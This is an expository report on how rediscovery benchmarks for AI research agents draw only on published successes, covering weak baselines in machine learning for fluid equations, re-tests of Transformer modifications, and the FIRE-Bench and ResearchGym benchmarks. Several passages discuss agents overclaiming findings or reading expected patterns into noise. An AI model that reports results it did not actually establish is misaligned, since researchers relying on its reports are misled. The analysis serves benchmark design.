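# Publication bias in choosing machine learning findings as rediscovery targets

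## What a rediscovery task is and which research it leaves out

A rediscovery task is a test in which an AI agent must reach a result that researchers have already published, while the testers withhold the answer, the method or both. The agent is usually a large language model with tools for writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Machine learning is a convenient source of these tasks because many of its experiments need only a computer and a few hours.

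Designers of rediscovery tasks want a known answer to grade against. Checking a new finding from an agent can take a lot of work. Most of that work has already been done for a published finding, so a grader only has to compare the agent's answer with it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *FIRE-Bench* for making tasks out of published papers.

Answer keys exist only for published work, and published work has mostly succeeded. In this report, a *direction* is any research question or idea that someone could spend effort on, whether or not it works out. A direction succeeds when it leads to a finding or to an improvement over the *baseline*, the existing method or score that a new idea competes with. It is a *dead end* if someone pursued it competently and got neither. The definition requires competence because a botched experiment is no evidence against an idea. Borji (2017),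 in *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, likewise distinguishes a negative result from no result, because a study with a missing control condition or a faulty measurement does not help answer the question.

*Publication bias* is the tendency for positive or striking results to be published more often than null or negative ones. Borji credits the term to Theodore Sterling in 1959 and describes its everyday form, the file drawer, in which results that fail to support a hypothesis go unpublished. Researchers are less likely to submit such results, and reviewers are less likely to accept them. Borji thinks the problem is less pressing in computer vision than in biology because so much of the work is engineering. That may be right about the harm done by misleading papers, but it doesn't make dead ends much easier to count. If an engineer tries ten designs and publishes only the one that beat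 the baseline, the paper misleads nobody, but the nine failed designs are still missing from the literature.

### How a paper becomes a task

The designer of a rediscovery task picks one result from a paper, usually the main one, and writes down the question it answers, leaving out the conclusion, the experimental design, or whatever else the agent has to supply. The agent answers the question, and a grader, often another language model, compares that answer with the paper.

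A clear example from Wang and colleagues is based on *Lost in the Middle*, a paper on how language models use long inputs. They ask their agent how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in the input, but don't give it the published answer. That answer is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the relevant document is at the start or end of the input and lowest when it is in the middle. The agent has to find this curve by designing and running its own experiment.

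How much the designer removes varies a good deal. Some tests involve no experiments and ask the agent only for the target paper's hypothesis, given background material that the designer took from the paper. *Reconstruction* (2026) removes more. Its agents see only the target paper's bibliography, anonymised and limited to what existed before publication, and must propose the idea that the paper developed. Grading also varies. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the source paper's main finding into smaller discoveries for the grader to look for, while *Reconstruction* records only whether the proposal matches the paper's idea.

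All of these keep a known target. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) surveys research benchmarks and concludes that graders in the recent ones aimed at open-ended research still work from a predefined notion of success, either an expert's analysis or the source paper's findings.

### The four possible outcomes

Suppose an agent pursues a research direction and then reports either success or no success. The direction itself either works or doesn't, so there are four possible cases.

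| | Agent reports success | Agent reports no success |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction pays off** | Hit | Miss |
| **Direction is a dead end** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate*, calculated only from the top row, is how often an agent reports success on a direction that pays off. The *false-alarm rate*, calculated only from the bottom row, is how often it reports success on a direction that does not. Tasks built only from successful papers leave the bottom row empty, so running ten thousand of them would measure the hit rate very precisely but still give no estimate of the false-alarm rate.

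Two hypothetical agents, one careful and one careless, could each recover sixty out of a hundred published findings and so get identical rediscovery scores. But if both were also given a hundred dead ends, the careful agent might report a finding in five of them and the careless one in fifty. A laboratory that acted on the careless agent's reports would spend a lot of its time following up findings that aren't real.

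Graders of rediscovery tasks do catch some errors. An agent that reports the wrong finding loses marks, and Wang and colleagues count such claims as false positives. But every question behind those claims had a real finding to reach. An agent that overclaims on these questions probably also overclaims on questions with no real finding, though tasks that leave out the second kind don't let us measure how closely the two are related.

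A dead end is also different from a negative answer. One of the FIRE-Bench tasks comes from a paper reporting that language models cannot correct themselves. That result is negative, but the research direction succeeded because it produced a finding that other people wanted to read. To fill the bottom row, a designer would need questions that competent people investigated without finding anything that anyone would write a paper about.

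How much the empty row matters depends on the *base rate*, the share of directions tried in a given population that succeed. That share could be very different for all the ideas a doctoral student tries in a year and for the few that survive a pilot run, so the population has to be stated. If nearly all directions in the population succeed, an agent has few occasions for a false alarm, and the hit rate is most of what one needs to know. If few succeed, an agent working on that population will spend most of its time on directions that belong in the empty row, where nobody has tested it.

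### Three effects of starting from successes

The most obvious effect is that the agent does not have to choose the research direction. Before the task begins, somebody has already chosen to study the position of information in a long input over other questions about language models. *Reconstruction* gives the agent only part of that choice. The agent has to name the idea itself, but a finished paper's bibliography was compiled by someone who knew which paper they were writing, so it favors sources relevant to that paper.

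The agent can also infer that there is something to find, because a question with a grader attached presumably has an answer. In ordinary research, three failed experiments in a row are evidence that the idea is bad, and at some point the researcher should stop. In a rediscovery task, they more likely point to a bug in the agent's code, so the agent should keep searching. An agent may not reason this way, but it has the information to do so. Rediscovery tasks therefore don't test knowing when to give up, which is a large part of research skill.

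A rediscovery task also leaves out the work spent on directions that failed. If a group tries twenty directions and gets one paper, a task made from that paper tests the agent only on the direction that succeeded. *Yield* accounts for the failures, because it is the number of true successes divided by the number of directions attempted. An agent can have a high hit rate on rediscovery tasks and a low yield if most of the directions it chooses on its own fail.

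Experimenters can remove one of these effects while leaving another in place. If they assign the agent its directions but include unmarked dead ends, the agent is no longer assured that an answer exists, but it still doesn't choose what to work on. If they instead let it choose from a list of directions that are all known to work, it does some choosing but can't pick a dead end. In either design, they may or may not count the compute used in failed attempts.

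### Why contamination is a separate problem

*Contamination* means that a model scores higher because it saw the answer in training or can look it up. Wang and colleagues call memorisation a central concern for this kind of test, and designers put real work into ruling it out, for example with the date cutoff in *Reconstruction*. Wang and colleagues compared agents' performance on papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs and found no strong sign of contamination, though they describe the analysis as coarse.

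None of this work addresses how targets are selected. If a designer turned a paper into a task the night before it appeared, for a model with no internet access, the model could not have seen the answer. But it would still get a direction that somebody else picked, and it could still infer that the direction leads to a result. It would also spend no effort on the projects that the researchers abandoned along the way.

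Conversely, a test can include plenty of dead ends and still have a contaminated score if the model remembers from an online discussion that those ideas fail.

### An early precedent: BACON

The same problem arose decades ago with programs that had no training data to memorise. Starting in the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON, which searched tables of measurements for scientific laws. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) describes how BACON.4 found Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit.

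BACON.4 received a table of the distances and periods of six planets. Its main rules were to divide one quantity by the other if they rose together and to multiply them if one rose while the other fell. It then added the result to the table as a new column and repeated the process. Distance and period rise together, so the program divided distance by period. This ratio fell as distance rose, so it multiplied the ratio by distance. Multiplying that product by the ratio gave the cube of the distance divided by the square of the period, which was the same for all six planets.

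Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that BACON started from a representation its authors had prepared by hand, and that it works only in a world of "hand-picked, pre-structured data". Kepler had to choose among many kinds of data and many ways of reading them. Giving the program a table that already contains the two relevant variables removes that difficulty.

The history supports them. Heeffer notes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that Kepler had worked on the astronomical observations for seventeen years when he found the law. The right relation occurred to him in March 1618, but he miscalculated, rejected the idea as false, and returned to it only in May. Someone who knew that a law related those two columns would have rechecked the arithmetic at once. Heeffer also lists eleven hypotheses that Kepler tried about the refraction of light, all of which failed. When BACON.4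 rediscovered the law of refraction that Kepler had missed, its input already contained most of the answer, the sines of the angles.

Still, the step that remained for the program was not trivial. For *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), researchers gave fourteen people the right two columns of planetary data, with no labels and no hint of the source. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close.

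Simon and colleagues state that their program BACON had discovered nothing new to science, and concede that until such a program makes a new discovery, critics may claim that the programmers supplied the knowledge. They looked for signs of this in the program and judged it reasonably free of them. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) mainly studied how to get from given data to laws, leaving aside how scientists come to have the data, and asked whether the program's processes were sufficient for this. They also noticed that, in hindsight, the law for the temperature of mixed liquids follows so easily from the assumption that heat is conserved that it is hard to see why able eighteenth-century scientists struggled with it.

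Their larger claim was that scientific discovery is a special case of ordinary problem solving. The rediscoveries support this for the step from a table to a law. But the main experiments that Simon and colleagues summarise all end in laws that science had already accepted, so BACON's bottom row is empty too, and tables of numbers offer many chances for a false alarm. Heeffer gives the example of the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the spacing of the planets. It fits well out to Uranus, with the dwarf planet Ceres filling a gap, but breaks down at Neptune. A program that searches for regularities could easily report such a rule as a discovery, and no number of successful runs on Kepler's data would show how often it does so.

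## How selective the published record is: machine learning for fluid equations

A benchmark designer who searched published papers for dead ends to fill the empty row would probably find few about using neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers in this area in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* and found that very few reported a failure.

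Fluid equations are partial differential equations, which relate rates of change in space and time. Engineers usually solve them approximately, with a program that divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on such solutions might give a good enough answer sooner. McGreivy and Hakim think speed is the only advantage it is likely to have, because networks have trouble with unfamiliar conditions and can become unstable. The main question is therefore whether the network beat the standard solver. This makes the area convenient for studying unreported failures, because a failure is easy to recognise if anyone reports it.

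### Counting the failures

McGreivy and Hakim first looked at all 400 articles that had cited one prominent paper in the area by June 2023. The abstracts of 232 articles mentioned how well a method had performed. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

They treat these articles as approximately a random sample, which seems generous. People who cite a successful paper are often building on it, and authors put their best results in the abstract, so the count would miss a failure described only later in the paper. Still, authors also state their main finding in the abstract, so the count describes well what a task designer has to choose from.

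Their second count was a systematic review. They searched for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed, or some proxy for speed, with a standard solver's. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning beat the standard solver, 4 reported that it lost, and 2 had similar or mixed results.

An unbiased literature would also show a success rate near 93 percent if networks really did beat standard solvers nearly every time, so the rate alone does not prove bias. The quality of the comparisons is the reason to doubt that networks perform this well.

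### How a weak baseline turns a null result into a positive one

A baseline is weak if the comparison understates how well the existing method can do. To avoid this, McGreivy and Hakim require comparing at equal accuracy or equal running time, and using a standard solver that is efficient for the equation.

Speed comparisons need to account for accuracy. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid and has an error of 0.01 percent, while a network takes one second and has an error of 1 percent. The authors report that their network is a hundred times faster. But on a coarser grid, the same solver might reach a 1 percent error in half a second, which is 200 times faster than on the fine grid and twice as fast as the network. The authors can make this misleading comparison without faking anything, because they already ran the fine-grid solver to make their training data and have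 its running time available.

Of the 76 articles claiming a win, 60 broke at least one of the rules, giving the paper's headline figure of 79 percent. Two more were doubtful and 14 looked fair. These are judgement calls, although McGreivy and Hakim passed an article on a rule when they were unsure. They also wrote to the articles' authors, received 15 responses, six of which expressed disagreement, and changed six entries as a result.

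Their re-runs are harder to dispute. They repeated the comparison from ten of the articles with a stronger baseline. The table shows six of the ten.

| Problem | Published result for the network | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Advection, DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Incompressible flow, learned correction to a solver | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
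| Burgers' equation, learned discretisation | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |
| Burgers' equation, physics-informed DeepONet | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The standard solver outperformed the network in seven of the ten cases. In the other three, the network kept a smaller advantage. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so we shouldn't conclude that 70 percent of the claims in the area are false. But the re-runs show that a weak baseline can change the sign of a result as well as its size.

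The third row of the table covers the prominent paper whose citations supplied the 400 articles. Its authors later repeated the work with a much faster type of standard solver and found that it beat a similar network. Their follow-up is one of the four articles in the review that report machine learning doing worse than a standard solver.

Some failures are never published, and others are reported as successes. The second kind is probably worse for a task designer, who can guess that unpublished work exists but can't tell from an abstract that a reported 24-fold speed-up is really a slowdown.

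### Evidence that authors leave out bad news

McGreivy and Hakim also looked at physics-informed neural networks, which learn a solution by being penalised whenever their output violates the equation. Everyone in the area knows that, for ordinary forward problems, these networks take far longer than a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim collected 60 articles in which researchers had used such a network and had also run a standard solver to check its accuracy. The researchers must have known which was faster, but only 7 of the articles reported the speed comparison anywhere, and only 5 did so in the abstract. Among the 76 articles claiming to outperform a standard solver, 61 mentioned relative speed or the amount of computation in the abstract.

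Part of the large contrast between 5 in 60 and 61 in 76 comes from how McGreivy and Hakim built the two groups. An article could enter the review only if it compared speeds, while the articles on physics-informed networks had no such requirement. The 53 articles that left the comparison out are stronger evidence of reporting bias, although their authors may have seen no point in repeating what readers already knew. McGreivy and Hakim say that they have evidence of reporting bias rather than proof.

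They attribute the inefficient baselines partly to causes specific to this field, such as machine learning researchers who don't know the numerical methods well and numerical analysts who seldom publish benchmarks. I would not expect a 79 percent rate of weak baselines in image classification, for example, where researchers share standard test sets. But the incentive to report successes and leave out failures is much more general across machine learning.

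### Psychology has a comparison group

A useful comparison would be a published record in which a bad result can't prevent publication. Psychology has something close to this in Registered Reports, where a journal reviews the question and methods before the authors collect data and commits to publishing the paper whatever they find.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 96 percent of 152 standard psychology papers and 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, calls this a controlled test, but it is less controlled than that suggests because researchers chose their own format. Researchers who have a risky hypothesis or are repeating an experiment they doubt have more reason to want the guaranteed publication that Registered Reports offer. Those who choose Registered Reports may also be more careful than average.

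O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, points out that Scheel and colleagues looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, and researchers writing a standard paper may put a successful one first. Scheel and colleagues also drew their Registered Reports and standard papers largely from different journals. O'Mahony therefore matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two standard papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and coded every hypothesis. On average, 78 percent of a standard paper's hypotheses had at least partial support, against 46 percent in a Registered Report. This gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large. The coders knew which format they were reading, which could have affected their judgement, and matching on topic does not control for researchers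 saving their riskier ideas for Registered Reports.

Even the part of the gap that reflects bias is only partly publication bias in the strict sense. Researchers writing a standard paper can try several analyses and report the one that worked. Registered Reports make this harder because researchers have to commit to an analysis in advance. The format therefore reduces both missing failures and false successes, and we can't tell from the difference between 96 and 44 percent how much of each there was. For the same reason, neither figure is a base rate for research directions.

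Machine learning has no comparison group of this size. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar arrangement for deep learning, in which reviewers would accept a paper based on its hypothesis and experimental design. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) reports that registering studies in advance has not caught on in machine learning, and attributes this partly to the field's pace. However, some machine learning researchers do test batches of published improvements under the same conditions.

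### How many published improvements survive a re-test

The best-known re-test concerns the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. Researchers have published many modifications to it, usually with results showing an improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) implemented more than forty of them in one codebase. They used the same training settings in nearly every case, kept either model size or computation roughly constant where they could, and tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

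Most of the modifications gave no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mainly small changes, such as a different activation function, or modifications that made the model larger or slower. Some of the other helpful ones had been invented in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that an improvement can depend on details of the code that nobody thought to mention.

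Narang and colleagues considered whether flaws in their own re-testing could explain the poor results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six said it was correct, and the other six didn't answer. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt. The best reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This is decent evidence about one design, but they didn't make the same effort for the others. They argue that a really useful modification shouldn't need much tuning.

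In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and larger models. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varied by chance, then compared each modification's effect with that variation. At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications scored clearly above the baseline, six scored clearly below it, and seven were not clearly different from it.

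With 19 comparisons, however, some modifications may pass by luck. If none of them had any effect and each had a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 percent. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, 5 percent divided by 19, and two modifications passed. When they tried larger models, with 3 billion parameters, one of the two failed to train on three separate attempts.

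Several modifications that failed the strict test probably do help a little, so counting only one improvement in 19 as real would be too harsh. Seven of the more promising modifications completed training at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline there, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Two of these had been too close to call at the smaller size, and one of those two gained the most at the larger size. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they are, but the gains are more than four times the typical variation they measured in the smaller baseline.

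A failed re-test does not show that the original result was false. Zhao and colleagues did not tune each method separately. Their version of one modification, HyperConnections, lacked a component that its inventors had used, and the inventors had reported success on a far larger model. A fairer conclusion is that many published improvements are smaller or hold in fewer settings than a reader would assume, and that some may not exist.

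### What this does to rediscovery tasks

Because the published record is selective, a task designer won't find dead ends by sampling papers more carefully. Even a random draw from the whole literature on fluid equations, with no preference for famous or exciting results, would yield almost nothing but reported successes.

Second, some of the answer keys are wrong. For example, a designer might use the advection result in the table above to set the task of finding whether the network is faster than a standard solver, and by how much. The answer in the key would be "24 times faster". A careful agent would coarsen the solver's grid until the two methods were equally accurate, find that the network is ten times slower, and get no marks, while a less careful agent that timed the solver on its original grid would get full marks.

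If 20 of 100 targets were false, an agent that always found the truth could score at most 80. An agent that tended to repeat the original authors' mistakes might well score higher. We would then be choosing agents partly for their willingness to use weak baselines, which is a bad habit to encourage in agents that might later do research without an answer key.

Choosing prominent papers doesn't protect against this. Of the ten most cited articles in McGreivy and Hakim's review that claimed a win, only one made a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim also noticed that articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, so a designer who looks for striking results is likely to pick more articles with unfair comparisons.

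Weak baselines do the most damage in tasks about whether a new method beats an old one. The shape of a relationship, like the U-shaped curve in the *Lost in the Middle* task, doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to make a rival method work. If the task supplies a baseline and scores the agent on how much it improves on that baseline, a weak one has the opposite effect and makes the agent look better than it is.

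Designers can reduce false targets by re-running the key comparison themselves or by using only results that have survived an independent re-test. Both seem worth doing. But the more false targets they remove, the more certain it is that every direction in the benchmark works, which makes the absence of failed directions a slightly bigger problem.

### Publishing failures, and knowing when to believe them

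The more direct remedy is for researchers to publish what didn't work, as Karl and colleagues argue for machine learning. They distinguish between new methods that fail to beat existing ones and established methods that turn out to perform worse than people thought. Negative results about established methods get published more often, and some have been very useful. Work in 1994 on why recurrent networks were so hard to train led to the long short-term memory network, which its inventors designed to avoid the problem. A new method that fails usually goes unpublished, so other groups may spend time and computing power on the same idea. Karl and colleagues want reviewers to stop treating a performance gain as the test of whether a paper is worth reading, though they don't want negative results to make up most of the literature.

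Lee argues that leaving failed experiments in the file drawer used to make sense because finding somebody else's failure took longer than repeating it, but that language models that can search huge numbers of documents have changed this. Lee also suspects that models trained on a literature full of successes overestimate how often experiments succeed, and proposes testing this by having them predict the outcomes of several hundred completed clinical trials. Lee had not run the test, so the suspicion is a plausible guess.

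The main objection to negative results is that they may only reflect poor settings, the wrong test problem or a bug in the code. Karl and colleagues answer that positive results have the same weakness, because a small gain can come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of dataset. They think the solution in both cases is better experiments and reviewing.

I think this is right about small gains but misses an asymmetry between successes and failures. One properly run experiment is enough to show that a method can work well, but a failure rules out only the versions somebody tried. Even the 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, more than most abandoned ideas get, don't rule out that a twenty-sixth would work. Gencoglu and colleagues accept that poor implementation may explain a failure, but they see this as another reason to publish, since someone else might implement the idea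 properly and find that it matters.

That possibility is a problem for task designers. Lee sorts failures into those where the method was flawed, those where a sound experiment found nothing, and those where nobody can tell which it was. Only the second kind counts as a dead end. Many abandoned machine learning projects presumably belong to the third, because researchers tend to stop once an idea looks unpromising, long before they have shown that it can't work.

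The modifications that clearly did worse in Zhao and colleagues' re-test are better candidates, provided the task specifies the model size and training settings. Without those details, a designer could mistake a badly executed idea for a dead end, and would then record an agent's success with it as a false alarm.

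## FIRE-Bench and ResearchGym: tasks drawn from top conference papers

Rediscovery benchmarks usually draw on the best-regarded part of the literature. Wang and colleagues took most of the tasks in FIRE-Bench from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, treating acceptance there as a rough sign of impact and some assurance that reviewers have checked the findings. PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which agents get a whole paper and have to reimplement it, uses twenty papers that ICML selected in 2024 for talks or spotlights. These choices are sensible for anyone who needs a reliable answer key, but they also mean that a research direction had to succeed, and then impress reviewers, before it could become a task.

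### How thirty papers became FIRE-Bench

Wang and colleagues searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings for terms such as "language model". A small language model sorted the results, keeping papers that mainly analysed how language models behave and dropping those that mainly proposed an architecture, a benchmark or a training method. That left about 50 papers. Two authors read them and kept the 30 that had public data and models, a main experiment that could run within 24 hours on modest hardware, and a non-trivial finding that a grader could check against a figure or table.

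The filters were a little looser in practice. Five of the thirty papers come from outside the three conferences, including *Lost in the Middle*, which appeared in a journal.

The first two conditions have little to do with whether a research direction worked, but the third excludes any project that found nothing, even if somebody wrote it up.

To turn each paper into a question, Wang and colleagues had a language model break it down into a *research-problem tree*. The root is the paper's broad question, the branches are narrower questions, and each leaf is a specific experiment with a dataset, a method and a measure. They then picked the leaf behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and gave the agent the question one step above it. The agent also gets the datasets and the measure to use, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. This is harder than starting from the leaf,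 where the agent would only have to implement an experiment somebody else had designed.

In the *Lost in the Middle* task, the agent has to decide how many documents to put in the input, which positions to compare and how many questions to try at each. In one run, an agent used 20 documents and tried 200 questions at each position, for 4,000 prompts in all. The model it was testing answered 53 percent of questions correctly when the relevant document was among the first five, 43 percent when it was near the middle, and 45 percent when it was among the last five.

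Wang and colleagues instructed the model to keep dividing the tree until every branch ended in an experiment with a reported result, and to add nothing from outside the paper. If the researchers tested four explanations for a pattern and wrote up one, the other three would not appear in the tree. So selection happens when the designers choose the conferences, when they require a finding, and when they choose a main figure within the paper.

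### Scoring an agent claim by claim

A language model splits the agent's conclusion into separate factual claims and does the same to the passage of the paper that reports the result. It then checks which claims match. *Precision* is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, and *recall* is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The final score, F1, combines the two:

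F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent makes five claims, and the paper supports three of them, which cover three of the paper's four claims. The agent's precision is 60 percent, its recall is 75 percent and its F1 is about 67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by making one safe claim or by listing every possibility.

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times on each task, mostly in August 2025. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and OpenHands is an open-source one.

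| Agent | Language model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands | o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current agent would achieve.

The averages also hide large differences between runs. On a task about whether models can recognise that they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would give. This variation matters more in real research than in a benchmark, because a laboratory with three conflicting reports on an open question has no known answer to check them against.

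Some of the questions also reveal part of the answer. A researcher starting on a new topic wouldn't have this help, because nobody writing the question would have seen the result. One task comes from a paper on how a model's early mistake leads it to make further false statements. The agent has to find out what mechanisms "cause errors to snowball", which reveals that they do. In another task, the agent has to find out whether adding more model-written detail to simulated people makes the simulation systematically worse, which it does. The best agents averaged 80.9 and 88.6 on these two tasks, among the highest scores in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute the high scores to simple experimental procedures. That may well be the main reason, since agents did badly on some other questions that were just as leading.

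### A task where finding nothing scores zero

The FIRE-Bench task on racial bias in medicine is to determine whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The original researchers removed every indication of race from the clinical notes, added back one racial label at a time, and found bias when they compared the predictions.

Wang and colleagues report that every agent skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race. Claude Code and the GPT-5 version of OpenHands scored zero in all three runs, and the best average score was 34.2.

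An example in the paper's appendix doesn't fit this account. In that run, the agent did remove racial and ethnic cues from the notes of 100 patients, then made five versions of each note that differed only in the label. It found no significant difference in predicted cost or length of stay and concluded that GPT-3.5 was not biased in this setting.

This experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The agent could read only 182 of the model's 500 responses, and it noted that its prompt had probably encouraged the model to ignore race. But a better experiment with the same result would also contradict the answer key.

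The answer key may not always be exact. In another example, Wang and colleagues classify a similar null conclusion as a method error. The question was about costs and hospital stays, but the reference answer concerns expensive procedures and how the model perceives patients.

FIRE-Bench has no task where careful researchers looked for a bias and did not find it, so an agent that reports bias whenever it is asked about one would do well on the benchmark's bias tasks.

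### Selection for striking answers

About a dozen of the thirty papers in FIRE-Bench have titles that describe a weakness in language models, for example that they cannot correct their own reasoning, are not robust at multiple choice, or don't always say what they think. The benchmark's bias is therefore not towards good news about models, though the research directions that led to these negative findings were all successful.

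The missing papers are the ones in which researchers suspected a weakness but the models performed about as well as expected. Such papers are hard to get into a leading conference. An agent that always expected to find a flaw would therefore do rather well on these tasks. If a laboratory then used that agent to check models for problems, the agent could report flaws that don't exist.

### How FIRE-Bench treats contradictory and alternative findings

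An agent might lose precision for a true finding that isn't in the paper. To see how often this happened, Wang and colleagues sorted the claims that had counted against precision into four types. Between 42 and 71 percent, depending on the agent, contradicted the published finding. Others were unrelated to the question or generalised too far. Only 4.5 to 10.9 percent were plausible alternatives. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents were mostly making mistakes rather than independent discoveries.

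That is probably right for these agents, since an agent that scores 100 on one run and zero on the next is clearly making mistakes. But the sorting is only reliable if the published finding is true. If a paper overstated its result, an agent's correct claim would also count as a contradiction, and someone would have to re-run the experiment to tell it from a mistake. The plausible alternatives lower an agent's precision as much as the mistakes do.

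The run on *Lost in the Middle* described above shows how a known answer can influence the reading of ambiguous data. Accuracy recovered from 43 percent in the middle to 45 percent at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent's test gave a *z* value of about 1.08, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The agent still reported a possible mild rebound, which agrees with the published U-shaped curve. In another example from the same task, an agent reported only that accuracy drops in later positions. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure of analysis because the agent did not notice a slight recovery at the end.

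If the second agent's data looked like the first agent's, leaving out the recovery was defensible. Someone who already knows that the curve is U-shaped will tend to see the second half of the U in noisy data. Scoring agents against the published curve favours those that interpret noisy data in a way that matches it.

### What the cutoff comparison can detect

Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. Because the earlier papers might have been easier, they rated the difficulty of each task and compared only tasks with similar ratings.

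On hard tasks, OpenHands' average score was higher for the later papers, rising from 15.4 to 24.8 with o4-mini and from 22.6 to 31.0 with GPT-5. But on medium tasks, its average with GPT-5 fell from 44.5 to 23.1. Some of these groups contain only one or two tasks, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect of memory.

However many tasks it included, this comparison could not detect the effect of choosing successful questions. As a simplification, suppose an agent's score is the sum of its skill, *S*, the advantage of working on a question that is known to have an answer, *A*, and the help it gets from memory, *M*. Then:

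Score on earlier papers = *S* + *A* + *M*

Score on later papers = *S* + *A*

Difference = *M*

The advantage *A* cancels out, however large it is, because Wang and colleagues used the same filters for both groups of papers.

### ResearchGym: tasks with a baseline to beat

For *ResearchGym*, by contrast, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) excluded analysis papers and kept those that propose a new method. They started with 1,387 papers that four major conferences had selected for talks, spotlights or highlights in 2025. They used a language model and simple filters to narrow these to 90 with public code and data and modest hardware needs, then chose five by hand.

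ResearchGym takes the code from each paper and removes the new method, but keeps the datasets, evaluation scripts and baselines. The agent has to invent a method and test it. It can't lose marks for finding a good alternative to the paper's method, and the score comes from the paper's evaluation script rather than a language model's opinion.

But the agent gets a much stronger hint that success is possible. It sees a table of baseline scores with a blank row for its own method. It is instructed to beat the baselines "with a significant margin", use all the time available, and stop only when it has run out of ideas. It can't get credit for a well-supported report that the baseline is hard to beat.

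Garikaparthi and colleagues also put each removed method back into the code and checked that it came close to the published scores. This check protects well against the overstated results that McGreivy and Hakim found in work on fluid equations. It also means that every task has a baseline that somebody has confirmed can be beaten.

The starter code can also give agents a hint about the solution. One task is to teach a model new classes of object without making it forget old ones. The original paper's solution builds on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Garikaparthi and colleagues left general LoRA code in place because the baselines use it, and acknowledge that this could steer agents. In more than twenty runs on this task, every method the agent proposed combined LoRA with a penalty for changing important weights.

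### What the agents achieved on ResearchGym

The main agent used GPT-5 and made three runs on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model usage per run. The table gives its best result on the primary part of each task.

| Task | Measure | Agent's best | Baseline | Authors' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes | Accuracy | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Processing materials-science text | Micro-F1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
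| Matching images and text | Text from image | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| | Image from text | 70.0 | 69.9 | 70.3 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | First measure | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| | Second measure | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Reinforcement learning from generated data | Average return | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The agent beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5 percent, on the time-series task. It completed only about a quarter of the 39 sub-tasks, which are mostly the same problem on different datasets. Garikaparthi and colleagues emphasise that the successful run also outperformed the original paper's method. That is impressive, but the 11.5 percent gain is an average of two measures, and the agent was 31 percent above the baseline on one and 8 percent below it on the other.

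Garikaparthi and colleagues compare tasks by dividing the agent's score by the score of the original paper's method, so 1 means equal performance. This can make an agent look closer to success than it was. The best run on learning new classes scored 0.94, but the baseline supplied with the starter code would score about 0.99.

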